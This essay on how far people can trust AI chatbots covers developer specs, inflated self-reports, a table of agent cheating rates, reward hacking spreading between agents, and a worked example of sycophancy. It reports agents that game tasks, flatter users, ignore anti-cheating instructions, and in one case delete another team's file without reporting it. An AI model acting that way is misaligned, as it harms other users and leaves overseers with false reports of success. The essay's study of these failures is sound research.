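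Some developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec explains, among other things, whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's own come first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training.

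Documents like these are good evidence of purpose, meaning what the makers intended, and outsiders can compare a model's conduct with them. But they describe a target that training may miss. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that its methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in every respect.

A model's description of its own behaviour does not establish how it actually behaves, because it can learn to describe good conduct from its training text. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), a study of altruism, found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour were on average 11.9 percentage points more favourable than their measured behaviour, and that three-quarters of the models overstated their altruism.

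Better evidence comes from watching what models do when a task offers a way to cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

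| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. The user had asked for more space and got it, so a log of completed tasks would record a success. Cheating can therefore make a system's performance look better while defeating the purpose of the work.

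The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, also scored 4.1 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8. A user could not have predicted how often a model would cheat from published rules. Anthropic's constitution covers its Claude models in general, yet Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

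Users also cannot assume that a more capable model is more honest. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The news site CyberScoop, which covered the findings, says that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to how capable it was. When users challenged the models, fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from AI, notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to them in their reasoning.

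An AI system that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to copy, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. A company that tests one agent alone and then puts hundreds to work together is therefore using a different system from the one it tested.

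### Flattery

A model is *sycophantic* when it agrees with its users or praises them more than the facts justify. Developers can cause this without intending to, because they often train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being told they are right. Young cites research in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers the user had suggested.

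Flattery can raise trust while capability falls. Suppose a user asks an assistant 100 yes-or-no questions and has an opinion on each. The user is right on 70 and the assistant on 80, and their errors are unrelated. The user cannot check the answers, so they judge the assistant by how often it agrees with them.

| | Independent assistant | Assistant that gives way in half of all disagreements |
|---|---|---|
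| Agrees with the user | 62 | 81 |
| Is actually right | 80 | 75 |
| Corrects one of the user's 30 mistakes | 24 | 12 |

The flattering assistant is slightly worse, although it seems much better. It is also only half as useful to this user, who needed it mainly for the questions they had got wrong. The user can't tell this from the conversation, because each missing correction looks like agreement.

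In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. It had already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic. Sycophancy remains a problem. Gray Swan lists a rate of 17.0 per cent on its sycophancy test for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November 2026.

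It is less certain how much flattery raises trust in everyday use. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that whether a chatbot mostly flatters its user or offers suitable challenge may substantially influence trust, dependence and the user's own reasoning. This is plausible but still a hypothesis. Some users will notice the flattery and trust the chatbot less, particularly if they know the subject well.

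### Old concepts or new ones

Fabes and colleagues think that performance, process and purpose explain only part of how people respond to chatbots. Researchers developed these concepts for machines that do a limited task with a measurable result, whereas a conversation can cover any subject. A chatbot with a memory also adapts to its user, so by the 500th conversation it behaves differently from how it did in the first ten. The company may also have changed the underlying model without telling the user.

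The evidence offered against the older concepts of trust comes from studies of people who use chatbots over weeks or months. In a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start were more likely to become emotionally dependent on it. A study that followed users of a companion chatbot found that their trust and openness deepened over time. These results show that relationships with chatbots develop and that people differ a lot in how they respond, but not that the older concepts fail. A user's trust might deepen simply because the chatbot has been useful and seems well disposed towards them.

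Wisniewski and colleagues take the opposite approach and apply the existing concepts to AI. In their model, how much trust a system deserves depends on the range of good and bad outcomes it is likely to produce in a particular situation. On this view, uneven ability is no reason to abandon the model, because it can be measured in each situation. Anthis and colleagues' experiment gives this approach some support, since people relied less on a tool that made more errors.

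On this view, users and researchers need better evidence for each ground for trust. For performance, they would want results on the kind of task the user has, including failures. For process, they could change part of the question and see whether the answer changes, as the hint experiments do, instead of relying on the model's explanation. For purpose, they would want independent tests of how the model behaves, as well as the published rules.

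This seems the better starting point, because each of these tests has already revealed something users would want to know. But inferring one ground for trust from another is riskier than with ordinary automation. A language model may build a good record using a method that fails on the next question, give a clear explanation that leaves out what mattered, or complete a task by cheating.

*Assistant or Actor?* points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, its user has to judge whether it should have taken that action at all, as well as whether it did it correctly. Research on automation could mostly ignore the first question, since a system such as lane-keeping doesn't choose which actions to take. Answering it requires the idea of discretion, which is an old one in trust between people. Baier's babysitter who painted the nursery purple made the same kind of mistake as the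 agent that deleted another team's file, because both went beyond the discretion they had.

The strongest case for a new concept is the chatbot that changes with its user. In Lee and See's loop, experience can change the operator's trust, but the machine stays the same unless it breaks down or someone repairs it. If a user's trust leads them to share more, and the chatbot then becomes more agreeable in response, trust has changed the chatbot it is supposed to match. Fabes and colleagues offer a framework for studying this but no new data. To find out whether it matters, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and measure both their trust in the chatbot and its accuracy with each of them.
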